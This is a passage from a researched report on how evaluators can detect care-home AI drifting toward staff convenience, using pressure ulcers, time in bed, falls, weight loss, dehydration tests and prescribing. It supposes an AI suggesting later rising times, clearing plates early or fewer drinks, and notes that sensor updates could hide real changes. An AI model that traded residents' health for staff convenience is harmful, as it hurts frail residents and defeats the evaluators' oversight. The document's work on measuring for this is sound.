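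In early 2013, nurses in five Norwegian homes examined the skin of 155 residents, and Hansen and Fossum then searched the same residents' notes for pressure ulcers. The nurses found ulcers on 33 residents and the notes recorded them for 38, but only 18 residents were in both groups. The notes did not mention an ulcer for 15 of the 33 residents who had one on examination, and they recorded ulcers for 20 residents where the nurses found none.

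Some of those 20 may have healed, because the notes covered three months and the nurses examined residents only once. The 15 missing cases are harder to explain. Many of them may have been mild, since 20 of the 33 ulcers were stage 1, but severity was poorly recorded too. The nurses found seven ulcers at stage 3 or 4, while the notes listed only two at those stages and gave no grade for 17.

The notes also left out care that residents were getting. They mentioned a pressure-relieving mattress for only ten of the 59 residents lying on one, and a turning routine for only five of the 23 who had one. An evaluator who read only the notes would have missed the other 18 turning routines.

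Even this comparison somewhat favored the homes. Most of the examiners were the wards' own nurses, with two hours of training, and nurses from outside might have found more. The study also left out residents who were dying or whom staff thought too unwell to take part.

### Counting existing ulcers or new ones

Evaluators can measure pressure ulcers by prevalence, the share of residents who have one on a given day, or by incidence, the share of initially ulcer-free residents who develop one over a given period. In the Ontario data, 8.4% of residents had an ulcer at the first assessment. Of the rest, 3.9% had one at the next assessment, typically 91 days later.

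Prevalence is easier to collect, but it mixes up several things. If ulcers are uncommon and the home is in a steady state, then roughly:

prevalence = new ulcers per day per resident × average number of days an ulcer lasts

Prevalence will be lower in a home that heals ulcers faster, even if just as many residents develop them, and higher in a home that admits people from hospital with deep wounds. Incidence is the better measure for detecting convenience drift because it leaves out ulcers that residents already had when the measurement period began.

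Incidence indicators are noisier than prevalence indicators. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators* (Hutchinson, Milke and colleagues, 2010) describes an early test that followed homes in two US states over three quarters. Homes' scores in one quarter correlated with those in another at 0.8 or more for 20 of the 25 prevalence indicators, compared with 0.23 to 0.64 for the incidence indicators.

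This noise would be a serious problem for Ruth's home. Suppose it has 60 residents without an ulcer. At the Ontario rate, it should expect 2.3 new ulcers in three months. If an AI's advice raised the risk by half, the expected number would be 3.5. But even with no change in risk, the home would see four or more new ulcers in about one three-month period in five. A single home therefore can't learn much from a few months of ulcer counts, even if staff record them honestly, but a chain with fifty homes could.

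### Why time in bed should move first

If the AI moves Ruth's suggested rising time from 8:00 to 10:30 and the carers accept, she spends two and a half more hours in bed that day. Any pressure ulcer would develop later, and most residents who stay in bed late will never get one. Time in bed can also be measured for every resident every day, while only a handful of ulcers are counted each quarter. An evaluator should therefore be able to detect a change in time in bed well before a change in the number of ulcers.

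The disadvantage is that time in bed is not itself a harm, and Ruth sometimes needs a lie-in. It is also an imperfect guide to pressure. If staff move a resident from bed to a reclining chair at 8:00 and leave her there until supper, she spends little of the day in bed but may hardly move. Staff can also turn a resident less often without changing her hours in bed. Evaluators therefore need to measure position and steps as well as hours in bed, and no single method measures all three.

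### Staff entry and hourly observation

The cheapest way to measure time in bed is to have staff record it. Older versions of the MDS produced an indicator of "bedfast" residents, those who spend nearly all their time in bed or a recliner. AHRQ's *Percent of long-stay nursing home residents who spend most of their time* reports that 4.2% of long-stay residents in the US were bedfast in 2005. That figure is surprisingly low, and researchers who observed residents directly found more who were bedfast.

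Barbara Bates-Jensen, a nursing researcher at UCLA, and her colleagues tested the indicator in *The Minimum Data Set bedfast quality indicator* (2004). They studied 451 residents in 15 homes, comparing homes that reported many bedfast residents with homes that reported few. Observers checked where each resident was every hour from 7:00 to 19:00. In the homes that reported many, residents were in bed at 43% of the checks, or about five of the twelve hours, compared with 34%, or about four hours, in the others. In the homes that reported many, 18% of residents spent more than 22 hours a day in bed, compared with 8% in the others.

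So the indicator identified the homes where residents spent longer in bed, but it understated how many residents were bedfast because every home undercounted them.

Residents of the homes with more bedfast people were active more often, and reported getting more help with walking, than residents of the homes with fewer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if time in bed were a simple measure of neglect. The homes with more bedfast people may have had frailer residents and worked harder to keep them moving, or their staff may have paid more attention to mobility and so also filled in the form more honestly. The study was not designed to test which explanation is right, but either would make it unfair to rank homes by their residents' hours in bed. Comparing a home with its own past is safer, provided that its residents have not become much frailer.

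Hourly observation is hard for staff or software to influence, and it needs no equipment on the resident. But someone has to walk the corridors all day, so it suits an occasional audit better than continuous monitoring. Staff may get people up when they see an observer coming. If the observer watches for only twelve hours, time in bed at night has to be guessed.

Nurses' general ratings of mobility are no substitute for tracking pressure ulcers or time in bed. Kennerly and colleagues compared sensor data on the movement of 913 residents in nine US homes with nurses' ratings on the Braden Scale, a common checklist of ulcer risk. Residents rated as more mobile tended to move more, and the researchers concluded that nurses can rely on the ratings to plan prevention. That seems fair for sorting residents into broad groups. But the ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in any measure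 of movement, so they would be a poor way to notice that one resident now gets up two hours later.

### Accelerometers

Kennerly and colleagues studied residents who wore an accelerometer, a small sensor that registers movement and tilt, on the upper chest. It took a reading every ten seconds, day and night. The software classed a resident as upright when the torso was at 50 degrees or more to the ground, as lying below that, and as walking after nine steps forward. On average, residents spent about 15 hours a day lying and 8 upright. Those who walked did so about seven times a day, for three and a half minutes at a time.

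These 15 hours only approximate time in bed, because a chest sensor can't distinguish a bed from a reclining chair and counts someone propped up against pillows as upright. This hardly matters for pressure ulcers, since a recliner presses on the skin too, but checking whether carers got Ruth out of bed requires a bed sensor as well.

Where the device sits on the body also affects what it catches. *Accelerometric Trunk Sensors to Detect Changes of Body Positions in Immobile Patients* reports a 24-hour test on 30 patients. Sensors on the trunk detected every change of position that staff had written down, plus a few that patients had made by themselves. Sensors on the thigh detected only 66%. The trunk sensors also showed that 27 of the 30 patients had spent more than four hours in one position, and one had stayed put for nearly 20. (The staff notes served as the standard here, so the 100%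 says nothing about turns that staff did not record and the sensor also missed.)

A thigh sensor can distinguish sitting from standing. In *Objectively Measured Activity Patterns among Adults in Residential Aged Care*, Australian residents wore one for up to a week. During waking hours, they spent a median of 12.4 hours a day sitting or lying, 1.9 hours standing and 21 minutes stepping. They walked so little that losing even one trip to the dining room would be a noticeable change.

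But only 48% of the people approached agreed to take part, and the study excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, so Ruth would not have been eligible. People with dementia may pull a device off or be unable to consent to wearing it, so movement records from wearables could end up describing the residents least at risk.

### Bed sensors

Bed sensors are placed in or under the mattress, or on the wall above the bed, so residents don't have to wear anything. Homes already use some of these sensors for other purposes. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* describes one that lets staff check from elsewhere whether a resident is in bed. *Deriving Multiple-Layer Information from a Motion-Sensing Mattress for Precision Care* reports a twelve-week trial of 24 sensing mattresses in a dementia nursing home. The mattresses logged time in and out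 of bed and flagged areas under prolonged pressure.

An evaluator looking for drift toward staff convenience needs to know how long residents spend in bed, but researchers have rarely tested how accurately sensors measure this, as Kulhánek, Hošková and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Accuracy of Bed-Occupancy With a tina.care Bed Sensor*. Accuracy figures are easier to find for bed exits. In *Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) for Elderly Wandering Behavior*, for example, a system detected exits with more than 98.8% accuracy in a laboratory.

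Their own pilot compared a radar sensor above the bed with a human observer's log. It covered 32 people in 53 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes, mostly on a Czech hospital's geriatric and follow-up ward. The sensor was right 94% of the time. It detected people for 99% of the time they were in bed (its sensitivity) and showed an empty bed for 89% of the time they were out of it (its specificity). The sensor's maker funded the study and employed two of its authors. The pilot also excluded moments when someone was sitting on the bed, which are common and awkward cases in a care home.

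The errors matter less for detecting change than one might expect. If they stayed the same all day, the sensor would record:

recorded hours = 0.99 × hours in bed + 0.11 × hours out of bed

If Ruth spends 15 hours in bed, the sensor records 15.8. If her late rises take her to 17.5 hours, it records 18.0. The real increase of 2.5 hours shows up as 2.2, which is slightly too small but plain enough. (The real errors are less tidy. Part of the shortfall comes from a deliberate delay before the sensor reports an empty bed, so a resident who gets up often will collect more false minutes in bed.)

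A change in the sensor's settings is a bigger danger. When Kulhánek and colleagues raised the threshold for deciding that someone was in bed, specificity rose to 97% but sensitivity dropped to 56%. At that setting, the same 15 hours in bed would be recorded as 8.7. A software update could make Ruth appear to be out of bed for seven extra hours a day, or hide a real increase in her time in bed. Evaluators should ask for the raw signal and keep the threshold fixed.

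| Method | What it captures | Accuracy reported | Main weakness for detecting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff entry | Whether a resident is almost always in bed | All 15 homes in the bedfast study undercounted | Too coarse, and staff control it |
| Hourly observation | Where each resident is, by day | Served as the standard for checking staff entries | Costly; misses the night |
| Chest or trunk accelerometer | Lying, upright, turning; steps with some devices | 100% of documented position changes, in 30 patients | Can't tell a bed from a recliner; residents must wear it |
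| Radar bed sensor | Hours in and out of bed | 94% overall, in 32 people | Misses what happens in the chair; settings can change the result |

### What longer hours in bed go with

Bates-Jensen's group also asked why some residents spend so long in bed. *Many Nursing Home Residents Stuck in Bed* (Preidt, 2004), a report for the news service HealthDay, describes their larger study of 882 long-stay residents in 34 Southern California homes. Between 7:00 and 19:00, residents spent about three hours in bed in homes with more than 3.7 hours of staff time per resident per day, and about five hours in homes with less than 3.4.

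In *Setting-related influences on physical inactivity of older adults in residential care settings* (Douma, Volkers and colleagues, 2017), a home's staffing level was the strongest predictor of time in bed. The two-hour gap is close to the length of Ruth's lie-in. Time in bed is therefore a promising indicator of convenience drift, because it seems to respond to the same staff shortages that would lead carers to accept an AI's suggestions to get residents up late. This also makes false alarms likely. If Ruth's home loses two carers in the month that it updates its AI, her hours in bed may rise even if the update has no effect.

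Homes with more staff may differ in other ways, such as having richer or healthier residents. Another study in Douma and colleagues' review partly avoids this problem by comparing weekdays with weekends in the same nursing homes. Residents were less active at weekends, when observers also saw fewer staff looking after more residents. The Australian thigh-sensor study found no such difference between days of the week, but its participants could walk and had no cognitive impairment, so they probably needed less help getting up.

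In the Californian homes, residents who spent more of the day in bed also slept more in the daytime, ate less and were more isolated. The Japanese study *Association between bed‐rest time, food intake, and constipation* (Ushida, Wakabayashi and colleagues, 2025) divided 492 nursing home residents into those who spent at least nine hours a day out of bed and those who spent less. The first group ate 93.1% of the food they were served, and the second ate 85.2%. Constipation affected 6.0% of the first group and 18.5% of the second.

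The study doesn't establish that getting people up makes them eat, because it was cross-sectional (it recorded everything at about the same time) and the two groups had very different care needs. Residents who were up longer averaged 46 on the Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of independence in everyday tasks, while the others averaged 23. Of the residents with shorter hours out of bed, 37% were in Japan's highest category of care need, against 12% of the rest. An illness such as a chest infection could both keep a resident in bed and stop her from eating her lunch.

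Ushida and colleagues adjusted for age, dementia, independence and several other differences, and the associations remained. But adjustment only accounts for the differences included, and they did not include how much help each resident needed with eating. It also can't show whether the time in bed came first, since someone who is constipated may lose her appetite and prefer to lie down. The researchers say the causal relationship is unclear. A more informative study would follow residents as their hours in bed changed or, better, get a randomly chosen group up earlier.

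The study also shows the limits of relying on staff to enter data. Its figures for hours in bed came from the homes' own records, and two of the eight homes had left that item blank for almost every resident.

### Fewer falls, for different reasons

Time in bed and step counts would be most useful today for monitoring fall-prevention AI, because homes are already installing it and judging it by falls. Signature HealthCARE began using video sitters in four buildings and now has them in 20, according to Skilled Nursing News. The chain's chief nurse linked them to an 80% drop in falls, and some families have asked for their relatives to be included.

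Six care homes in Dorset, in the south of England, piloted an Ally Cares system that monitors sound and movement at night. *Dorset Council*, an outline of the project, explains that the software spends two weeks learning a resident's usual pattern, then alerts staff to coughing, speech, movement or a departure from that pattern. The project planned to use 184 sensors. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) compares the homes before and after installation. Falls dropped by 49.2%, unwitnessed bedroom falls by 58.2%, ambulance callouts by 63.7% and hospital transfers by 79.3%. Half the homes said that residents slept better.

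Like Signature's figure, Dorset's results come without a comparison group, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But suppose that all of it came from the AI. There would still be two quite different ways to get there, because:

number of falls = hours on foot × falls per hour on foot

If a home's residents spend 1,000 hours a month on their feet and fall once every 50 hours, the home has 20 falls a month. If staff halve the hourly risk by arriving sooner and offering an arm, falls drop to ten. Falls also drop to ten if residents spend only 500 hours on their feet at the same hourly risk. (This ignores the few falls from beds and chairs.) But residents who spend less time on their feet lose strength, so each remaining hour may become more dangerous, and some of the reduction may not last.

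Hours in bed and steps would tell the two homes apart, especially if the evaluator separates day from night:

| Possible reason for fewer falls | Daytime hours in bed | Night-time hours in bed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff come sooner and walk with residents | Same or fewer | Same | Same or more |
| Residents sleep better and get up less at night | Same or fewer | More | Fewer at night only |
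| Staff settle residents back into bed | More | More | Fewer |
| Staff keep residents in chairs | Same or fewer | Same | Fewer |

Quicker help probably played a part in Dorset. The system is designed to alert staff as soon as someone stirs, and the councillor responsible for adult social care credited the real-time alerts. It also works at night, when most residents would want to be in bed anyway, so it has less scope to reduce walking. Evidence from a larger English scheme also supports this explanation. *Smart lights reduce falls in care homes* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that Lancaster University evaluated 800 AI-powered lights in 80 homes and found that they could reduce the chance of a fall by nearly a third. Staff also responded faster, according to Leah's *Care homes cut falls and response times*.

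Nothing in the published results suggests that either Signature's system or Dorset's harmed anyone, but the results don't include the measurements needed to tell the explanations apart. Dorset planned to track falls, ambulances, hospital stays and the satisfaction of residents and staff, but neither walking nor time in bed was on its list. The system could not easily have supplied the daytime figures, because the advice is to switch its sensors off during the day. Separate step counters, worn by a sample of residents for a week before installation and a week some months after, would have provided much of the missing evidence.

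Skin checks would be worth adding too. Two-thirds of the Dorset homes cut back their scheduled night checks. This clearly benefits residents who sleep soundly and can turn over by themselves, because nobody opens their doors at three in the morning. But a carer may use the night round to move a resident who can't turn. Homes can keep those visits while dropping the others, and an ulcer count would confirm that they had kept them.

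### How residents and staff see movement alarms

Devices that alert staff when someone tries to get up are much older than AI, and research on them gives some idea of how they can affect walking. In *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies, 11 of them in aged care. Most of the studies were about pads that sound when a person's weight lifts off them. The review excluded video monitoring, so it doesn't directly apply to Signature's sitters.

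Whether alarms prevent falls is uncertain. Some staff called them vital, while others said they did nothing about the reason a person wanted to get up. Staff in some studies thought alarms worked well for people who knew to stop moving when they heard the sound, which means they counted preventing falls by reducing walking as a success. Hospital nurses worried that an alarm might leave a patient agitated or immobile and so raise the risk of a pressure ulcer or a later fall.

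Alarms can increase or reduce staff workload. Staff complained of noise and false alerts, and in some care homes they switched alarms off, left batteries dead or claimed a pager was broken. In before-and-after studies of newer alarms built into the bed, most staff said their workload had gone down. Some homes stopped using alarms partly because carers had begun to wait for the sound instead of learning when a resident was likely to need the toilet.

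In one British hospital study, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff. In a Dutch care home study, 18% of staff did. According to Stephen and colleagues, CMS classed alarms as a passive restraint in 2017 because they make people feel less free to move.

Patients' answers depended heavily on how they were asked. On questionnaires, they mostly rated alarms as comfortable and unobtrusive, but in interviews they spoke far more often of feeling offended, restricted or watched than of feeling reassured. Almost all of this evidence comes from hospitals. Of the 11 aged care studies, five included the views of residents or relatives alongside those of staff, and none focused on residents or relatives. A resident who has stopped trying to get up because a buzzer sounds each time may never tell a researcher, but a count of her steps would show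 that she is moving less.

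## Do weight loss and dehydration show whether residents are helped to eat and drink?

Ruth, a resident, finishes lunch in forty minutes if a carer sits beside her and prompts her, but otherwise she eats a few mouthfuls and stops after ten. An AI that suggested clearing the plates once residents stopped eating would free a carer for half an hour, and the carer would probably accept the suggestion.

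Serving fewer drinks saves staff time, because they have to pour each drink, sometimes hold the cup, and later take the resident to the toilet. Jimoh, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Beverage Intake and Drinking Patterns*, interviewed 188 residents of 56 English care homes, and 17% said they sometimes drank less to avoid needing the toilet at night. Older people also drink less to spare their carers, according to earlier research cited in the paper. An AI that learned to space out the drinks rounds might therefore meet little resistance from staff or residents.

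Residents have few drinks to spare. Staff told the researchers that they offered 8.8 drinks a day on average. In 150 ml cups, that is at most 1.3 litres, while European recommendations imply 1.6 litres a day for women and 2.0 for men. A researcher also followed 22 of the more able residents from 6:00 to 22:00 and weighed each cup before and after they drank. They drank 59% of their fluid between meals, including 10% with medication. Those who drank enough tended to drink more with their tablets and before breakfast, though the group was too small to be sure of either difference. Suggestions to let Ruth sleep until 10:30, or to give out the morning tablets at breakfast to save a round, look harmless but could remove those drinks.

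*Hydration Status in Older Adults* notes that people who retain fluid because of heart, kidney or severe liver disease should restrict their intake. An AI that suggests less fluid may therefore be giving the right advice, so an evaluator can't judge it by its suggestions alone and also has to check residents' weight and hydration. Weight is easy to measure but changes slowly, while dehydration develops within days but isn't something carers can reliably see.

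### Significant weight loss

One of Switzerland's national quality indicators, as defined in *Quality of care is what we make of it*, is the percentage of residents who have lost at least 5% of their weight in the last 30 days or at least 10% in the last 180 days. The MDS uses the same percentages over one month and six months. The calculation is:

percentage lost = (earlier weight − current weight) ÷ earlier weight × 100

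Suppose Ruth weighs 60.0 kg on 1 March and 56.8 kg on 31 March. She has lost 3.2 kg, or 5.3%, so she counts under the 30-day rule. But hurried meals are more likely to cause a slow decline. If she loses 1 kg a month, she loses less than 2% in any 30 days and takes six months to reach the 10% threshold of 54.0 kg. The vendor could have updated the AI several times by then.

Every resident in a home can lose weight without anyone crossing either threshold. If 60 residents each weigh 60 kg and lose half a kilogram a month, each will have lost 3 kg, or 5%, after 180 days, and the indicator will still be zero. An evaluator with access to the raw weights should track both the average weight change and the number of residents who cross a threshold.

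### Missed weighings, water and expected losses

Weighing someone who can't stand takes a hoist or a chair scale, and often two carers. On a short-staffed day, the residents most at risk are therefore the easiest to skip. The MDS form has a single code for "no or unknown" weight loss, so a home can enter the same code for a resident it never weighed as for one who lost no weight.

Suppose staff weigh 50 of 60 residents and find four with significant weight loss, or 8%. If three of the ten they skipped also had significant loss, the true figure is seven in 60, or nearly 12%. An evaluator should report the share of residents weighed alongside the weight-loss rate. Weights that are identical to the decimal point month after month are also suspicious.

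Changes in body water can hide or imitate a loss of fat and muscle, since a litre of water weighs a kilogram. A resident with heart failure may gain 3 kg of fluid in her legs while losing 3 kg of fat and muscle, and the scale will show no change. If a doctor then prescribes a drug to remove the fluid, she may lose 3 kg in a week while eating as much as before. The speed of the loss offers a clue, because people lose fat and muscle more slowly than 1 kg a day. The expert panel in Paulis, Everink and colleagues' *Diagnosing dehydration in the nursing home* (2020) accepted a loss faster than that as a sign of dehydration.

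Some weight loss is intended or expected. A doctor may have put a resident on a diet, and people close to death often stop wanting food, so pressing them to eat would be unkind. It is reasonable to leave both groups out of the indicator, but the home's staff and doctors decide who belongs in them, and a resident whom nobody has helped to eat for three months can look much like one who is dying. An evaluator should therefore calculate the figure with and without these exclusions. The count should also include residents who have died since the last weighing, at their last known weight, or it will miss the worst cases.

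Even accurate weights don't show why a resident is losing weight. Cancer, bad teeth, trouble swallowing and advancing dementia can all make people thinner, even in homes where staff help patiently at every meal. Consistent with this, Estabrooks and colleagues' informants ranked unexplained weight loss low for sensitivity to care. Getting up later may also contribute, since the Japanese residents who spent more time out of bed ate more of their food. If weights start to fall, the most direct check is for outside observers to visit a few lunches unannounced and time how long carers spend helping each resident.

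### Measuring dehydration in the blood

When Ruth drinks too little, the fluid outside her cells shrinks, and the salts, sugar and other particles in it become more concentrated. Water then moves out of her cells to even out the concentration. These changes trigger thirst and make the kidneys retain water, but both responses weaken with age. Vomiting, diarrhoea and bleeding cause a different kind of dehydration, in which the body loses salt along with water, so the concentration doesn't rise.

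Serum osmolality is the concentration of dissolved particles in the liquid part of the blood, in milliosmoles per kilogram (mOsm/kg). A laboratory can measure it by finding the temperature at which a sample freezes, because dissolved particles lower the freezing point. Researchers commonly divide the results into three bands:

- From 275 to just under 295 mOsm/kg is normal.
- From 295 to 300 mOsm/kg is impending dehydration.
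- Above 300 mOsm/kg is current low-intake dehydration.

The European Society for Clinical Nutrition and Metabolism (ESPEN) recommends this test in its guideline on older people, as Beck, Seemer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Narrative Review of Low-Intake Dehydration in Older Adults*. Where a laboratory can't measure osmolality directly, the guideline accepts an estimate from four common blood results, all in millimoles per litre:

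osmolarity = 1.86 × (sodium + potassium) + 1.15 × glucose + urea + 14

Osmolarity is measured in particles per litre instead of per kilogram, and here the two values are close. Bunn and Hooper (2019), in *Signs and symptoms of low-intake dehydration do not work in older care*, give the same equation with an extra term for alcohol, which is zero if the resident has had none. They propose that anyone with an estimate above 295 should get help to drink more and then a direct measurement.

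Suppose Ruth's sodium is 142, her potassium 4.2, her glucose 6.5 and her urea 9.0:

1.86 × 146.2 + 1.15 × 6.5 + 9.0 + 14 = 302.4

This puts her above 300, even though her sodium is normal. Such cases are common. *Diagnostic accuracy of calculated serum osmolarity to predict dehydration in older people* found that 19% of the older people it examined had an osmolality above 300, but only 4% had raised sodium.

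The estimate produces many false alarms. Beck and colleagues describe a study of 90 older emergency patients in which it detected 90% of those with dehydration, but only 26% of the patients it flagged were dehydrated. High glucose also raises both the estimate and the true osmolality without any shortage of water. If Ruth's glucose were 12 instead of 6.5, her estimate would rise by 6.3. An evaluator should therefore check whether a rise in a home's average comes from glucose.

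Pourhassan, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of calculated serum osmolarity versus clinical impression for identifying dehydration*, compared the estimate with doctors' judgement in a German hospital. The estimate was 295 or more in 51 of the 105 patients whom doctors considered dehydrated, and in 121 of the 347 whom they did not. The two agreed poorly, but these figures don't show which was wrong. The doctors were looking for any lack of fluid, including the kind that doesn't raise osmolality, and they relied partly on signs such as dry skin.

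### Why carers can't see it

The DRIE study (Dehydration Recognition In our Elders) tested how well such signs detect dehydration in care home residents. It covered the same 188 people Jimoh and colleagues interviewed, with an average age of 86. Researchers checked for 49 signs and symptoms, including a dry tongue, sunken eyes, thirst, a fast pulse, and pinched skin that was slow to flatten. They made these checks within two hours of taking blood, without knowing the blood test result.

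Bunn and Hooper set a modest standard in advance. A yes-or-no sign had to correctly identify more than 70% of the residents with dehydration and more than 70% of those without it. A sign measured on a scale, such as pulse, needed an area under the curve above 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

None of the 49 signs met the standard, although 20% of the residents had current dehydration and another 28% had impending dehydration. Even researchers who had trained together often disagreed about what they saw, and their agreement was no better than fair for 13 of the signs.

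The study excluded people with heart or kidney failure and anyone managers thought too ill or frail, and it had too few cases to assess rare signs such as cracked lips. It also didn't test whether combining several weak signs would work better. Still, its results mean that neither an AI trained on carers' observations of dry mouths nor an evaluator who relied on them would learn much about who was dehydrated.

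### What staff notice and do

*Dehydration in the nursing home* (Paulis, Everink and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 250 registered nurses and 226 certified nurse assistants in Dutch nursing homes, which began in February 2020. Staff first answered an open question about what made them think of dehydration. The most common answers were confusion (32%), a change in urine colour (30%), passing less urine (29%), drowsiness (28%) and skin that had lost its elasticity (25%). Fewer than 5% mentioned that the resident was drinking less, but nearly all of the same staff picked this sign when they chose from a list.

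The researchers then asked what staff did after noticing each of 16 signs. Roughly four-fifths of the answers included telling a doctor or nurse practitioner, and just over half included giving more fluid. Nurses started a drinks chart in 46% of answers and assistants in 29%. Only about 3% of answers included requesting a blood test. A doctor may order one after hearing from the nurse, so this doesn't imply neglect, but it means a resident usually gets a test only after someone has noticed a sign. DRIE found those signs unreliable. Jimoh and colleagues also found no relationship between which residents staff thought were at risk and which were dehydrated.

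These are staff's own accounts, and some of them may have described what they ought to do rather than what they did. When asked for the recommended daily fluid intake, they gave a median of 1.4 litres, while Dutch guidelines recommend 1.7. Only 22% had received any training on dehydration since qualifying.

Drinks charts are a weak substitute for a blood test. Paraíso-Pueyo, Vallès-Carvajal and colleagues (2026), in *Hydration and Dehydration Prevention in Nursing Homes*, interviewed 18 nurses and assistants and two managers at a Spanish home. The home's system recorded whether a resident had drunk something but not how much, and staff did not always fill it in. One manager objected that entering data at a computer takes time away from care. An AI that filled in the chart from carers' spoken notes would save that time, but it still could not measure how much was left in the cup.

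### How common is dehydration?

*Low-intake dehydration prevalence in non-hospitalised older adults* (Parkinson, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 studies that measured osmolality directly. About 26% of participants, who included people living in their own homes, were above 300 mOsm/kg (the abstract gives 24%). In long-term care the figure was 34%, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 61%.

The choice of marker can greatly change the measured prevalence of dehydration. Parkinson and colleagues combined studies of how much people drank, counted anyone below 1.5 litres a day as dehydrated, and found a prevalence of 77%. In an earlier review of nursing homes, which they cite, rates ranged from 0.8% to 38.5%, and the reviewers suggested that differences in measurement might explain the range. That can't be the whole explanation, because rates in individual long-term care studies ranged from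 about 5% to 89% even when all of them used osmolality.

Parkinson and colleagues see this variation as a sign that good support can prevent dehydration. They may be right, but the studies also differed in how ill people were and when researchers took the blood. Older people are more dehydrated in the morning, and only eight of the 29 osmolality studies in the review reported the time of day. So a national average is a poor standard for Ruth's home. An evaluator should use the same marker, cut-off and time of day each time, and compare the home with its own earlier results.

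### Is osmolality practical in nursing homes?

ESPEN recommends osmolality and advises against relying on physical signs. The doctors and advanced nurse practitioners whom Paulis and colleagues consulted for their 2020 study reached a different conclusion. They came from nine countries, worked with nursing home residents, and answered up to three rounds of questionnaires. The researchers kept a test only if at least 75% of the panel called it relevant and at least 75% called it feasible.

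In the second round, 30 of the 32 experts called raised osmolality relevant, but only 18 thought testing for it was feasible in a nursing home. More than two-thirds of the panel worked in homes with no formal agreement for 24-hour hospital laboratory support. The panel settled on two steps. Staff first look for warning signs, including some that DRIE had found unreliable, such as a furrowed tongue. Blood tests for sodium, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and red blood cells then confirm the diagnosis. Of the 30 experts who answered the final round, 24 accepted this as a standard.

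The panel's concern is reasonable for a doctor who needs an answer about a confused resident on a Friday evening, but an evaluator looking for drift toward staff convenience can wait a week. The DRIE team got samples from 56 homes to a hospital laboratory within four hours of taking them, which suggests that the obstacles are mainly cost and organisation.

The panel's preferred blood tests would not work well for an evaluator. Testing sodium alone misses most cases, and the estimate also requires glucose and urea. The experts considered urea relevant but not feasible to test in a nursing home. Paulis and colleagues argue that combining signs may work where single signs fail, and DRIE doesn't rule this out. But carers would still have to look for the signs, so the result would not be independent of staff.

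### Could blood tests serve as a tripwire?

Blood tests on a random sample of residents would give the most independent measure of dehydration. The evaluator would choose the residents, an outside nurse would take the blood, and a hospital laboratory would test it, so staff could affect the results only through the care they give. The visits would have to be unannounced so that carers couldn't hand out extra drinks beforehand.

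The main difficulty is getting enough samples. Suppose 20% of residents are dehydrated, as in DRIE, and convenience drift raises this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 290 samples before the change and 290 after. Comparing average osmolality instead would take about 190 each time, if results vary as much as they did in DRIE, because it uses more of the information in each sample. Both numbers would be higher in practice because residents of the same home tend to resemble each other. Ruth's home can't provide that many samples, but a large chain could.

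Each test also requires consent from the resident or someone acting for her, so the residents tested may not be typical. DRIE's 188 participants were about a tenth of the people living in those 56 homes.

Laboratories could calculate osmolarity from blood tests that doctors have already ordered, whenever the results include all four values needed. This would spare residents an extra needle. But doctors often order blood tests because a carer is worried, so who gets tested depends partly on staff. If carers in a home drifting toward staff convenience raised fewer concerns, fewer dehydrated residents would be tested, and the recorded rate of dehydration might fall even as residents drank less.

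Routine check-ups largely avoid this problem. The Spanish home gives residents a yearly blood test that includes sodium and potassium. If a chain of 50 homes with 60 residents each spread its yearly tests evenly over the year, it would get 250 results a month from residents who were due for a test, whether or not anyone was worried about them. This is close to a random sample, and the chain would only need to add glucose and urea where the test doesn't already include them. The sampling would not work if every home tested all its residents in the same month.

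An evaluator could also track what share of older patients admitted to hospital from a particular care-home chain are dehydrated when they arrive, though this would cover only people ill enough for hospital. Hooper, Parkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of low-intake dehydration in hospitalised older adults*, estimate that between a quarter and a third of all older patients arrive dehydrated. Laboratory results would be more reliable than the diagnoses in claims data, because doctors' diagnoses of dehydration often disagree with measured osmolality.

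A large chain could therefore use random samples or scheduled tests to trigger an investigation, while a single home could use them only as a rough check. But osmolality might not rise if staff offered fewer drinks. Beck and colleagues describe projects in which residents drank more when they had more opportunities, but that doesn't show whether their osmolality changed. *Detection of low urine output by measuring urinary biomarkers* reports that 138 patients, 98 of them from nursing homes, drank an average of 1.2 litres a day whether or not their osmolality was high. High osmolality was most closely linked to creatinine, which suggests that poor kidney function was part of the cause. Bunn and Hooper, however, say that one advantage of osmolality is that it resists the effects of kidney problems.

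Long-standing kidney disease is less of a problem when blood tests are used to detect a change than when they are used to diagnose dehydration, because it would raise results both before and after an AI update. It could still make a real change in drinking harder to detect. Until a study has tracked residents' osmolality through a change in drinks rounds, evaluators should also have an observer weigh what some residents drink over a full day, as Jimoh and colleagues did. This would reveal whether the AI had begun to space out the drinks, even if the blood results did not.

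## Can psychotropic prescribing show that residents are being sedated for convenience?

On some afternoons Ruth calls out for an hour before supper. She may need the toilet, be in pain, or want company. A carer who sits with her can usually find out which, but that takes 15 minutes the carer may not have. Giving her a sedating drug takes a minute and would also quieten her.

Residents sedated for convenience would often be given an antipsychotic, a psychotropic drug that doctors use for psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia. Antipsychotic prescribing is one of the few indicators that already have an outside source. Carers can't prescribe the drug, and the pharmacy that fills the prescription keeps a record that neither the carers nor a care AI can edit.

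### Small benefits and a higher risk of death

Dementia can make people agitated or aggressive, or make them wander and shout. According to *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* (Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues, 2020), this distresses staff, families and other residents, who then ask a doctor to "do something", and the doctor often prescribes an antipsychotic.

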